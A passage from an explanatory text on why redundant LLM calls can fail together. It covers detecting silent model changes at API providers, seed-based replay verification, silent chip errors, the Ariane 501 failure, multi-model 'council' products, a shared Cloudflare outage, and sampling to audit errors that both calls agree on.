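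Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. Tied tokens each come up half the time, but near temperature 0, a tiny change in either score breaks the tie. By the sampling formula, at a temperature of 0.001, a shift of 0.01 in one score changes the odds from even to about 22,000 to 1, so one token comes up almost every time.

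Even without a change, three replies to one such prompt would all match a quarter of the time, so the program uses five prompts. If the prompts behave independently, all five would give matching replies by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The AUROC was 0.9 on a similar benchmark. Of 53 commercial endpoints, 8 showed a lasting change within 23 days. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which recorded that requests for an older Mistral model now went to a different, larger one. If such a redirection sent requests for two supposedly different replicas to the same model, it could defeat a redundant system without anyone noticing.

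### Replaying a reply on a trusted copy

Statistical tests need many replies because sampling makes each one partly random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes that randomness by having the provider and the tester agree on a random seed. The tester then works out which token the provider should have chosen at each point.

1. At each step, common sampling software generates a random number for every token, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's score. The token with the highest total wins. This gives the same probabilities as the sampling formula.
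2. The tester runs the provider's finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than writing a new reply, and adds the same random numbers.
3. If the provider's token doesn't have the highest total, the tester records how far it falls short, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

In the earlier example of the smudged digit, at a temperature of 1, the 8 has a score of 2 and the 3 has a score of 1. If the shared random numbers are 0.3 for the 8 and 0.9 for the 3, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so a server that is working correctly must return the 8. If it returns a 3, the gap is 0.4. Differences in rounding can change the result when the totals are nearly equal, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and many such gaps point to a fault.

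In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens from servers working correctly matched the trusted copy exactly. They could detect a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999) from 300 tokens. A subtler change, lower precision in the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. They also simulated a sampling bug that picked one of the most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. The method detected the bug in a Llama model, but the standard version missed its mildest form in a Qwen model when the correctly working servers used different types of chip. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps allowed the method to detect it there too.

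The tester needs the model itself, so customers can't check a closed model such as Claude this way, although its provider can. Without a shared seed, customers can test an open model only at temperature 0, which uses no random numbers. A dishonest provider could then run the proper model for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for the rest.

Replaying a call detects service faults more precisely than comparing two ordinary calls, because an unlucky random sample doesn't raise an alarm. But it doesn't check whether the answer is correct. If the model tends to return the total by mistake, 1,380.00 will pass the check because a trusted copy of the model has the same tendency.

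### Chips that calculate wrongly

Some processors give wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they had found a few such processor cores per several thousand machines. A later survey of over a million processors at Alibaba found the problem in about 3.6 of every 10,000. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on up to 16,384 graphics chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent data corruption.

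These figures count faulty chips and interrupted training, not wrong replies. The rate of corrupted replies is probably much lower than the rate of faulty chips, because a faulty chip may miscalculate only a few operations and a model may give the right answer despite a small numerical error. However, one reply may depend on many chips, which would raise the rate.

Such a fault can also be repeatable. Engineers at Meta traced lost files to a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it handled some similar calculations correctly. Repeating the calculation on that core would have given the same wrong answer, and a customer usually can't choose which machine runs a duplicate call, so can't ensure that it runs on a different one.

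### Ariane flight 501

Running a backup on separate hardware did not help the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency launched on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its position and motion. One was in use, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software.

The software came from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had always been small enough, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The software then shut the unit down, as its designers had intended for a broken unit.

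The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The routine that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers had left it running to meet an Ariane 4 requirement.

According to the official inquiry, the designers had thought mainly of random hardware failures, for which switching to an identical backup is a sound response. On this flight, both units received nearly the same input and ran the same faulty conversion. The flight also shows that a shared fault can disable redundant units even when neither outputs a wrong value as valid. A third identical unit would have shut down too, but a simulation with Ariane 5's actual trajectory would have revealed the fault before launch.

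### Products that ask several models

Some products now send a user's question to models from several companies. Perplexity's Model Council, introduced in 2026, puts a question to three models and has another model combine their answers and point out differences. Microsoft's research assistant in Copilot has a similar mode, called Council, which presents reports by OpenAI and Anthropic models and describes where they agree and differ.

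Pointing out where the answers differ is a form of detection and leaves the decision to the user. Combining them into one answer is closer to masking, with a model's judgement replacing the vote. That model can choose a well-argued minority answer, which a vote can't, but it can also discard the only correct answer.

No independent accuracy figures for either feature seem to be public. The most useful figure would be how often the models are wrong when they all agree, because users are least likely to check those answers. When Kohli's judges were unanimous, they were wrong about one time in eleven on contested sentences, but that rate may not hold for research questions.

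### Outages at several providers

Calling two companies' models should also keep a system running when one company's service fails, but both services can fail together if they rely on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, many users lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Both relied on Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the web. Cloudflare attributed the outage to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated traffic. The file spread across its network and exceeded a limit in the software, which then failed.

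The fault came from a supplier the companies shared, not from the two models. A builder who compared only the models, or even the companies' data centres, would have missed this.

In the invoice program, an outage like this is easy to notice because neither call returns an answer, and the program pays nothing until the service comes back. A partial outage is riskier if the builder has set the program to accept a single figure when one provider is down. The program then keeps running without its check, while customers switching from the failed provider may be overloading the remaining one.

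### Errors that leave no record

A system's logs record crashes, delays and disagreements, but they don't mark a wrong answer as an error when the calls agree on it. When the overlapping pair of calls in the earlier table returns the same wrong amount, the log looks the same as it would for a correct payment.

Complaints fill only part of this gap, and unevenly. A supplier underpaid by 400.00 will probably write in, but one overpaid by the same amount may not. Public incident reports are likely to be uneven too, because people notice a Thai word in an English reply but not a plausible wrong total. A lack of reported shared errors is therefore very weak evidence that such errors are rare.

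The company can measure the errors that both calls share by having a clerk check a random sample of the invoices on which the calls agreed. With the overlapping pair of calls, 300 such invoices would contain about ten wrong amounts. If the clerk found none, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The clerk has to check against the original invoice, because a bad scan that caused both calls to make an error would mislead a person too.
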